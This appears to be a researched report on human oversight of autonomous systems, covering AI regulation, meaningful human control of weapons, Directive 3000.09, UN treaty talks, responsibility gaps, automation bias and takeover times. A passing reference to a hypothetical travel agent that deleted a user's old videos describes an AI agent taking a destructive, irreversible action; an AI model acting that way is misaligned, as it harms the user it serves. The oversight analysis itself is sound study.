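| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Binding law in force; guidance period planned before fines | Operators define when people intervene | Real-time monitoring, interruption and rollback | Documentation and inspections |
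| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Guidance | Limits on tools and data; approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions | Technical controls throughout the agent's life | Regular audits of the overseers |
| UK, prime minister's statement | Political call | None specified | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Incident reports and independent checks |

The rules also protect different people. Under Article 14, the overseer works for the organisation that uses the system, while the Chinese agent policy gives the user the final say. Neither rule gives bystanders any power, so a pedestrian in front of a delivery robot depends on someone else to stop it.

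Booking trips is not on the EU's high-risk list and probably isn't high-impact under Korean law, so the binding oversight duties in those laws would not apply to the travel agent from the earlier example. Consumer, payment and privacy law still would. Guidance from China and Singapore covers the agent far more directly, but much of it is voluntary.

### Is more oversight always safer?

People do not always judge an AI system's decisions well, partly because they often cannot see how it reached them. Walter, a specialist, points this out in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, and complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once somebody looks it over. Rules that add human checks also seem to assume that an extra check can only help.

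A made-up example shows how a check can do harm. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer catches 6 of the 10 but also overturns 1 percent of the 990 correct decisions, which is about 10. The result is 4 remaining mistakes and 10 new ones, or 14 in total, compared with 10 when nobody checked. In general, review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e · c > (1 − e) · f

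where e is the program's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With this reviewer, checking helps only if the program is wrong more than about 1.6 percent of the time. The same reviewer who improved last year's program could therefore make this year's better one worse.

However, some mistakes are often more harmful than others. If each of the program's mistakes is 20 times as harmful as one of the reviewer's, review reduces the total harm from 200 units to 90. Human approval is therefore easiest to justify where the machine's errors would be severe or irreversible, which is where the Singaporean guidance recommends it.

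The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of the program's errors as the program improves. People trust an accurate system more and are then less likely to notice when it fails, which *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the accuracy-trust paradox. The essay claims that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor seriously addresses such problems. Clause 4(b) mentions automation bias by name, so the first criticism is too harsh, but the second is fairer because the only remedy the clause offers is awareness.

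Human oversight can also lead companies to design less safe systems. Uber built a braking delay into its test car in Tempe and relied on the operator to make up for it. The company could hardly have defended that delay if the car had had no operator.

Whether more oversight helps depends on the kind added. Approvals take up attention, and a user who has to confirm 40 steps of a hotel booking will soon confirm them without reading. A spending cap or a better log takes up almost no attention while the system is running. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows for this difference by requiring oversight to be proportionate, but a cautious company may still find it easier to add another approval step than to work out which approvals matter.

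### Does a right to intervene amount to control?

The operator in Tempe could brake or steer at any time during the trip, but reacted too late. A right to intervene gives a person control only if they notice the problem, have time to act, and have both a working means of intervening and the authority to use it.

The rules cover these conditions unevenly. Article 14 covers noticing problems and having the means to intervene, and Article 26 adds the authority to do so. Authority is easy to overlook because it depends more on the employer than on the machine. A recruiter may be free to override a hiring program's rankings, but will rarely do so if each override requires a written explanation and the daily target is 300 applications. Korea's rollback duty helps when time is short, if the action is reversible. China's right to know helps users notice problems, but only if the agent reports soon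 enough.

An inspector could test whether human oversight gives real control by introducing a fault during an ordinary shift, without warning the staff, and timing how long they take to bring the system to a safe state. This takes far more work than confirming that a stop button exists, but a regulator who checks only for the button will approve some systems that nobody can stop in time.

People can also control a system without intervening. If the user's bank refuses any payment by the travel agent above 3,000 yuan, the user controls the agent's spending even while asleep. But such a limit only works for dangers that someone anticipated, and this one would not have saved the videos.

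## Decisions that should stay with people, and who answers for the rest

Many people believe that a machine should never make certain decisions, however tight the limits around it. Examples include sentencing a defendant, switching off life support and launching a nuclear weapon. Philosophers, soldiers and diplomats have argued most about the use of force in war. That debate also raises the question of who answers for the harm a machine's choice causes, which applies to robotaxis and software travel agents too.

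### The argument for keeping force in human hands

The usual argument has three premises:

1. A decision to use deadly force needs moral judgement and a person who can answer for it.
2. A machine can supply neither.
3. Human control supplies both.

If all three are true, people must keep control of deadly force.

The law of war gives the first premise much of its appeal. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. There is no formula for how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify, so a commander has to judge. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a person should have to make that decision and bear moral responsibility for each life lost.

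Critics reply that victims care much more about whether they are hit than about who deliberated beforehand. Someone killed by a shell fired from 20 km away got no individual consideration either, and the law often permits that. But a commander decided that a particular position was worth shelling at a particular hour, and should have considered who lived nearby. On this narrower premise, people have to judge each attack, with a known place, time and type of target, but not every shot. They have almost nothing to weigh when the target is a rocket falling toward a barracks.

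In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the best-known case that a robot does not need moral judgement if it obeys the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until a target is clearly identified. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, published in 2006, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. His design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from law and military orders and blocks any attack that breaks one.

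The weakness of this design is that the governor can check only what the perception software reports. If a classifier labels a farmer with a spade as an armed man, the governor will apply the correct rules to false information. Software errors can also spread further than a frightened soldier's mistake, because a faulty update can produce the same error in every weapon that receives it.

Still, the argument against Arkin that no machine could apply a standard as vague as proportionality is weaker than it was in 2009, because a language model can now write a competent assessment of an attack described to it. Getting an accurate description from a smoky street is harder. Arkin's comparison also leaves out a third option, in which a person starts each attack and the machine can only block it. That would keep much of the benefit Arkin hopes for. Even a robot that broke the law less often than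 soldiers would sometimes break it, and no court could try the robot for doing so.

People in full control of their weapons have committed most of history's war crimes, so human control does not guarantee judgement or accountability either. Control can also be nominal. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds checking each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a target. The Israeli military disputed the account. If the account is accurate, an officer was involved in every strike but contributed very little judgement.

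Supporters of human control reply that these are examples of bad control. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 to exclude such cases, but the term is of little use until someone says what makes control meaningful.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it, and its behaviour should change when those reasons or facts do. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace an outcome to at least one person involved in the system's design or use. That person has to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold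 them responsible for its effects.

A defensive gun on a warship, such as the American Phalanx, uses radar to find, follow and shoot at incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 6 km in 20 seconds, so the crew switches the gun to automatic in advance. At sea, with no civilian traffic nearby, "fast and heading for the ship" is a good stand-in for the crew's reason to fire, so the gun's behaviour tracks that reason fairly well. Responsibility is also easy to trace if a trained officer decides when to switch the gun on.

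Even here, one condition can be met while the other fails. During an exercise in the open Pacific in 1996, a Phalanx gun on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American aircraft towing the gun's practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. Tracking failed because everyone involved had an overwhelming reason to spare the aircraft and the gun did not respond to it. The tracing condition was still met, since investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order to fire too early.

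A loitering munition is a harder case. It is a drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose a commander sends one that homes in on radar signals to destroy air-defence radars anywhere in a 5 km square over the next two hours. After an hour, the enemy moves a radar next to a hospital. The commander would have a strong reason to call off the attack, but the munition detects the same signal as before and dives at the radar.

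Whether tracing also fails depends on what people know. A commander who understood that the munition could not recognise a hospital accepted that risk and can answer for it. But suppose the munition picks its targets with a learned classifier that the manufacturer replaced last week. The engineers who understand the new classifier know nothing about the town, and the commander, who does know it, has read only a one-page notice about the update. Many people contributed to the attack, but it may be that none of them understands enough about it to satisfy the tracing condition.

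The commander could reduce the risk without changing the hardware by limiting the flight to ten minutes over a military airfield. The situation would have less time to change, and fewer civilians would be in danger. As with the thermostat in Antarctica, the result depends on where the machine is used as much as on the machine itself.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon or approve its targets. A sufficiently discriminating weapon could therefore choose its own targets and still be under meaningful human control, which campaigners for a ban may find uncomfortable. The theory also leaves open which moral reasons are relevant when a commander, a government and the public disagree, and how well a weapon must track them, so it is more useful for diagnosing what went wrong than for certifying a weapon.

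### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses a different phrase, requiring that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input, even if an operator is supervising it and can override it.

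A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model. The same munition can therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its orders and modes of operation.

| Weapon and task | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship, with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
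| Loitering munition that can attack only the tank column its operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |

The senior review takes place twice, before formal development and before the military uses the weapon. Three top officials must agree each time. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Before use, they also check that operators have the training to understand the weapon's limits. These requirements resemble tracking and tracing and are more informative than the word "appropriate". In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the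 reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

The Department of Defense does not require a person to approve each attack, and it exempts cyber operations and mines from its directive. It also says minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets, so it accepts some risk of hitting the wrong target.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new edition kept the ambiguous wording about human judgement from 2012. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the rewrite had grown from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. The vagueness has a reasonable defence, since a ship's gun and a hunting drone need different amounts of human attention. But wording broad enough to cover every weapon gives a reviewer little ground for rejecting one. America's partners have not settled on a shared alternative. The Cove, an Australian Army website,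 identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, including Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement".

A congressional watchdog's report in October 2026 found that Pentagon officials working on weapons and other AI projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

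### The American rules under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. The update was due by 3 September, so the Pentagon may already have replaced the 2023 text.

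The White House also wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system or block its use. This would give the government control over its suppliers, which can conflict with limits the suppliers want. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

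Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident, so that an ally would close its bases to American forces.

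In June the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also require ways for operators to supervise and stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Republicans on the committee accepted the text, which came largely from Democrats. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgement would look like. The bill was apparently still open to changes on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards.

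The lawmakers also disagree with some analysts about what the directive should cover. A weapon may carry out only the last step, after software has combined sensor data, proposed targets and assigned drones to them. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting such software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would leave out a program that only suggests targets, because a person still approves them. The House version of the bill would go further by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Of the two proposals, only the House version addresses the concern about an officer approving names every 20 seconds.

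The Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command to use these weapons at scale. It plans for the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The UN review conference of November 2026

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the states gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The states will then decide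 whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account by a treaty supporter, describes how the wording changed a good deal in the last two days. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen had become a plan to negotiate an "instrument" that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included the prohibitions.

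The mandate does not forbid the experts from writing strong rules. But they too must work by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block those rules in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

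### The case for and against a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that states wrote the existing laws of war with human attackers in mind. A ban on indiscriminate attacks applies to a loitering munition, but it does not specify how long the munition may search or what its commander must know about its classifier. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Supporters also want states to act before such weapons are common, as they did in 1995 by banning blinding lasers, which no army had yet used widely.

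Russia maintains that existing law is enough, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Opponents can also raise practical objections. States would first have to agree on a definition, and Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means. Verification would be harder than for missiles, because two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for approval, and an army could change that with an update. If Arkin is right, a broad ban might also rule out weapons that would spare civilians.

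Military competition is probably the objection that matters most to governments. CSIS argues that the United States cannot wait because Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from each engagement. The evidence for this is mixed, since CSIS says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest. But the pressure is real, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone does not need the link.

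The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines supports both sides. Its supporters gave up on consensus and negotiated elsewhere, as Løvold recommends for autonomous weapons. More than 160 states joined, and the trade in such mines nearly ended, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers can change behaviour for decades, but the members that feel most threatened may leave it.

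Rules on how autonomous weapons are used look more workable than a ban on the technology. Limits on how long a munition may search, how large an area it may cover and what it may attack would not require inspectors to examine every drone's software in advance. After a suspicious strike, investigators could compare the weapon's records with its orders. But states would have to keep those records and hand them over, which few would do willingly in wartime.

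### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the second problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour to control it. The maker of a conventional machine has that knowledge and passes some of it to the user in the manual. But when a machine learns from experience, its maker and user may both be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them for some of the resulting harm, so society must give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

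Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, there would be a war crimes trial. Sparrow considers who could take the pilot's place:

- The programmers did not intend the attack, and they may have warned the army that the aircraft could act unpredictably.
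- The commander ordered a lawful mission, and did not determine the aircraft's choice of target.
- The aircraft made the choice, but a punishment has to be something the offender can suffer, and the aircraft cannot suffer.

Fighting a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, Sparrow argues, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

One reply is that the commander is responsible after all. Someone who releases a dog known to bite cannot escape blame by saying the dog chose the victim. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that nobody can predict its targets has taken the same kind of risk. This argument works well when the danger was known or obvious, but less well when a weapon passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody had thought of.

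Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller address that case in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). Engineers build a bridge to withstand a stated load and wind, but a freak storm may still bring it down without anyone being at fault. Simpson and Müller argue that regulators can set a tolerable failure rate for weapons in the same way. If the maker met the standard and the commander used the weapon properly, some deaths may be nobody's fault, as some deaths in war already are. Their argument requires that someone can measure the failure rate when an enemy is trying to cause failures.

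Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reply that there are several responsibility gaps, which need different remedies. Blame is only one kind of responsibility. People may also have a duty to explain what happened, to give the public an official account, or to prevent the next accident. Good logs help with an explanation, even if they show that nobody deserves punishment. From the first day of a project, a named manager can have a duty to prevent accidents.

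The gap is probably widest in criminal law. A war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who was careless about a munition often has neither. The rules on command responsibility cover crimes by subordinates whom a commander failed to stop or punish, but a munition cannot commit a crime. States still owe reparations for unlawful attacks by their forces, whatever the weapon. So a state may be responsible for the bombing Sparrow imagines even if no court can convict anyone for it.

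### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to a failure and rarely conclude that nobody was to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person blamed a moral crumple zone in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

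One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much early commentary blamed operator error, although the operators had acted on a misleading display.

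The crash of Uber's test car in Tempe followed a similar course. Prosecutors charged the operator and decided not to charge the company. The operator had been watching a video on a phone, so the charge had some basis. Elish argues that an operator can be at fault and still take a share of the blame far greater than their share of control.

This is a serious problem for policies that rely on a human in the loop. Adding an approver is the easiest way to close a responsibility gap on paper, because there is then always someone to name. The tracing condition helps distinguish a person who is really responsible from a scapegoat. If an approver could not have understood what the system was doing, or had only 20 seconds to decide, investigators should look beyond them to whoever designed the task and set the pace.

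### How the law fills the gap for civilian systems

Under civil law, a victim can receive compensation even if no one is found guilty. Lawmakers can decide in advance who pays, and several have done so for autonomous systems.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company that wants approval for a self-driving car to accept responsibility for how the car drives. If the car goes through a red light while driving itself and hits a cyclist, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drove. The regulator can fine the company, order changes or suspend the approval. The cyclist claims from the car's insurer under a 2018 act, without proving that anyone was careless, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

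The person in the seat still has some duties, such as staying fit to drive. If the car asks them to take over, their immunity ends when the warning period does. The act requires the warning to leave them enough time, so that they don't take the blame when a car hands over control a second before a crash. The car must also be able to cope safely if they do not respond. It is a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to give it false safety information. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

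The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers a much wider range of systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. Unpredictable behaviour of the kind Matthias described is therefore not a defence in itself. However, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence.

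People harmed by complex software often cannot prove what went wrong, because the company has the evidence. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose that evidence and will presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

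A user in Lisbon could claim for the old videos that the travel agent deleted, because the directive covers the destruction of personal data. Portuguese law would determine whether compensation includes their sentimental value. If the agent had instead bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day, the loss would be purely financial, and the user would have to rely on contract or consumer law.

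Under regulations that the Chinese city of Shenzhen introduced in 2022, if a self-driving car is at fault in a crash, its driver pays for the damage. If the car is fully autonomous and has no driver, the owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then claim the money back from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. The victim has someone to claim from straight away, but the owner bears the cost of proving a defect in software that only the manufacturer understands. In Britain, that task falls to insurers, who have far more money and expertise.

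Such laws settle who pays, which is what most victims need first, but they do less to establish who deserves blame, and a large company may treat compensation as a running cost. They also offer little help in war. US law bars claims against the government over the military's combat activities in wartime, and often shields contractors that built equipment to the government's specifications. The American military sometimes makes voluntary condolence payments to the families of civilians it has killed, without admitting fault.

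## Whether human supervisors can step in when needed

Many autonomous systems still depend on a person to prevent harm by watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this. Most of their findings are discouraging, although some arrangements work much better than others.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from the cockpit. It describes designers who consider operators slow and unreliable and want to replace them, so they automate every task they can specify. Operators are left with the remaining tasks, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

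Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new target level with a few small adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a novice.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the plant was behaving. Someone who has to act quickly in an emergency doesn't have that time. An emergency also takes more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong, even though the operator has had less practice.

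Monitoring the computer is hard because the company installed it to make decisions faster and better than a person can. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also mask a growing fault. If a car's brake starts to drag, cruise control opens the throttle further to hold the speed at 100 km/h, and the driver may notice nothing until the throttle is fully open.

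Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on skills from years of manual work, but their successors will not have those skills.

This argument drew on experience and older research rather than a new experiment. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) supports the part about losing skill. It covered four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

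The argument is much weaker where nobody needs to take over. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. A lift can stop between floors without an operator having to react quickly, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply shut itself down.

### Vigilance, automation bias and mode confusion

Supervisors can fail in several ways, which need different remedies. One is vigilance decline, the loss of attention over time when very little happens. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 percent after the first half hour and more slowly after that.

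Citing this work, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour. That claim is stronger than Mackworth's result, which shows only that attention declines. But even a modest decline matters if one missed signal can kill someone. Alarms help, but someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log helps less than managers might expect, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

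Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, can affect people even when they are alert. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced went from 82 percent correct when the suggestion was right to 46 percent when it was wrong. A hospital could reduce the bias by having radiologists record their own judgement before they see the system's suggestion.

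Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks a machine is in one mode but it is in another. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which nearly the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as fast. A more rested or more sceptical crew could have made the same mistake, so the remedy is a display that makes the two modes hard to confuse.

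### How far a car travels during a takeover

Even a supervisor who avoids all these failures needs time to take over. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 180 metres during a six-second takeover. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, stopping takes another 30² ÷ (2 × 7) = 64 metres. The car would therefore have to alert the driver about 244 metres before an obstacle.

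Six seconds is longer than the average takeover time in experiments. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds, although averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. Drivers were slower when holding a phone or tablet, and faster when the situation was urgent, the warning used sound or vibration, or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

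Designers have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 26 seconds. Some of these drivers could surely have reacted faster in an emergency, but the range shows how long people take when a warning doesn't seem urgent.

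Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily. Most such experiments use simulators and volunteers who expect something to happen, so drivers on an ordinary commute may well do worse.

### The operator in Tempe

Most takeover experiments begin with a warning, but the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe got her first alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The car did not alert her when it began its braking delay.

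The NTSB found from video recorded inside the car that she looked down toward her phone, which was playing a video, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with the pedestrian in plain view under street lights. Investigators calculated that a driver who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The average takeover in experiments takes almost that long.

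The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid possible radar interference, although later tests suggested that the system might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact.

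The operator's inattention seems more likely to have come from trust in the car than from vigilance decline alone. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes since the last interruption, and she had already looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on her first lap of the route. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and research cited by the NTSB shows that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Blaming only the operator would make her a moral crumple zone, but an attentive person probably could have intervened.

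### One operator for twenty vehicles

Robotaxis no longer carry an operator, but companies keep remote staff to help cars that get stuck. Suppose one remote operator looks after 20 vehicles, and each needs three minutes of help every two hours. The operator is then busy for 60 of every 120 minutes. If requests arrive at random, about half will come while the operator is helping another car and will have to wait.

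The average wait depends on how much the length of the calls varies. If most are short and a few are long, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

w = s · ρ / (1 − ρ)

where w is the average wait, s is the average length of a call and ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 20 vehicles, the average wait is 3 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 3 minutes. With 30 vehicles, the operator is busy 75 percent of the time and the average wait rises to nine minutes. With 40, the operator has no spare time and the queue keeps growing. In practice the waits would be somewhat shorter, because a car that is already waiting does not make new requests.

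An operator's wait time stays down to three minutes because the operator is idle half the time, though a manager might see this as a waste of money. Sharing staff is a better way to save than cutting that idle time. When two operators jointly look after 40 vehicles, each is still busy half the time, but only a third of requests have to wait and the average wait falls to one minute.

All these figures assume that the cars get stuck independently. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and all 20 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits 57 minutes, so a local fault can stop the whole fleet. Even a one-minute wait is too long for remote staff to prevent a crash, though they can help a car that has already stopped safely.

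### The strike at Minab

Military staff who approve targets usually have more than a few seconds to decide, but they often depend on information assembled by other people and machines. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 156 civilians died, including 120 children; other counts differ. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps select targets. With its help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

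Maven's part in this strike is disputed, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. There is more agreement that the intelligence was outdated. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Satellite images showed that the school had playgrounds and had been separated from the base between 2013 and 2016. Three people told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

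Accounts of the strike on an Iranian school differ on how much AI contributed. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Former military leaders told Semafor that the site would probably have been on a target list compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI, old images and staff cuts among the causes, according to a summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the administration.

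Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying "a human made that final call, not Claude".

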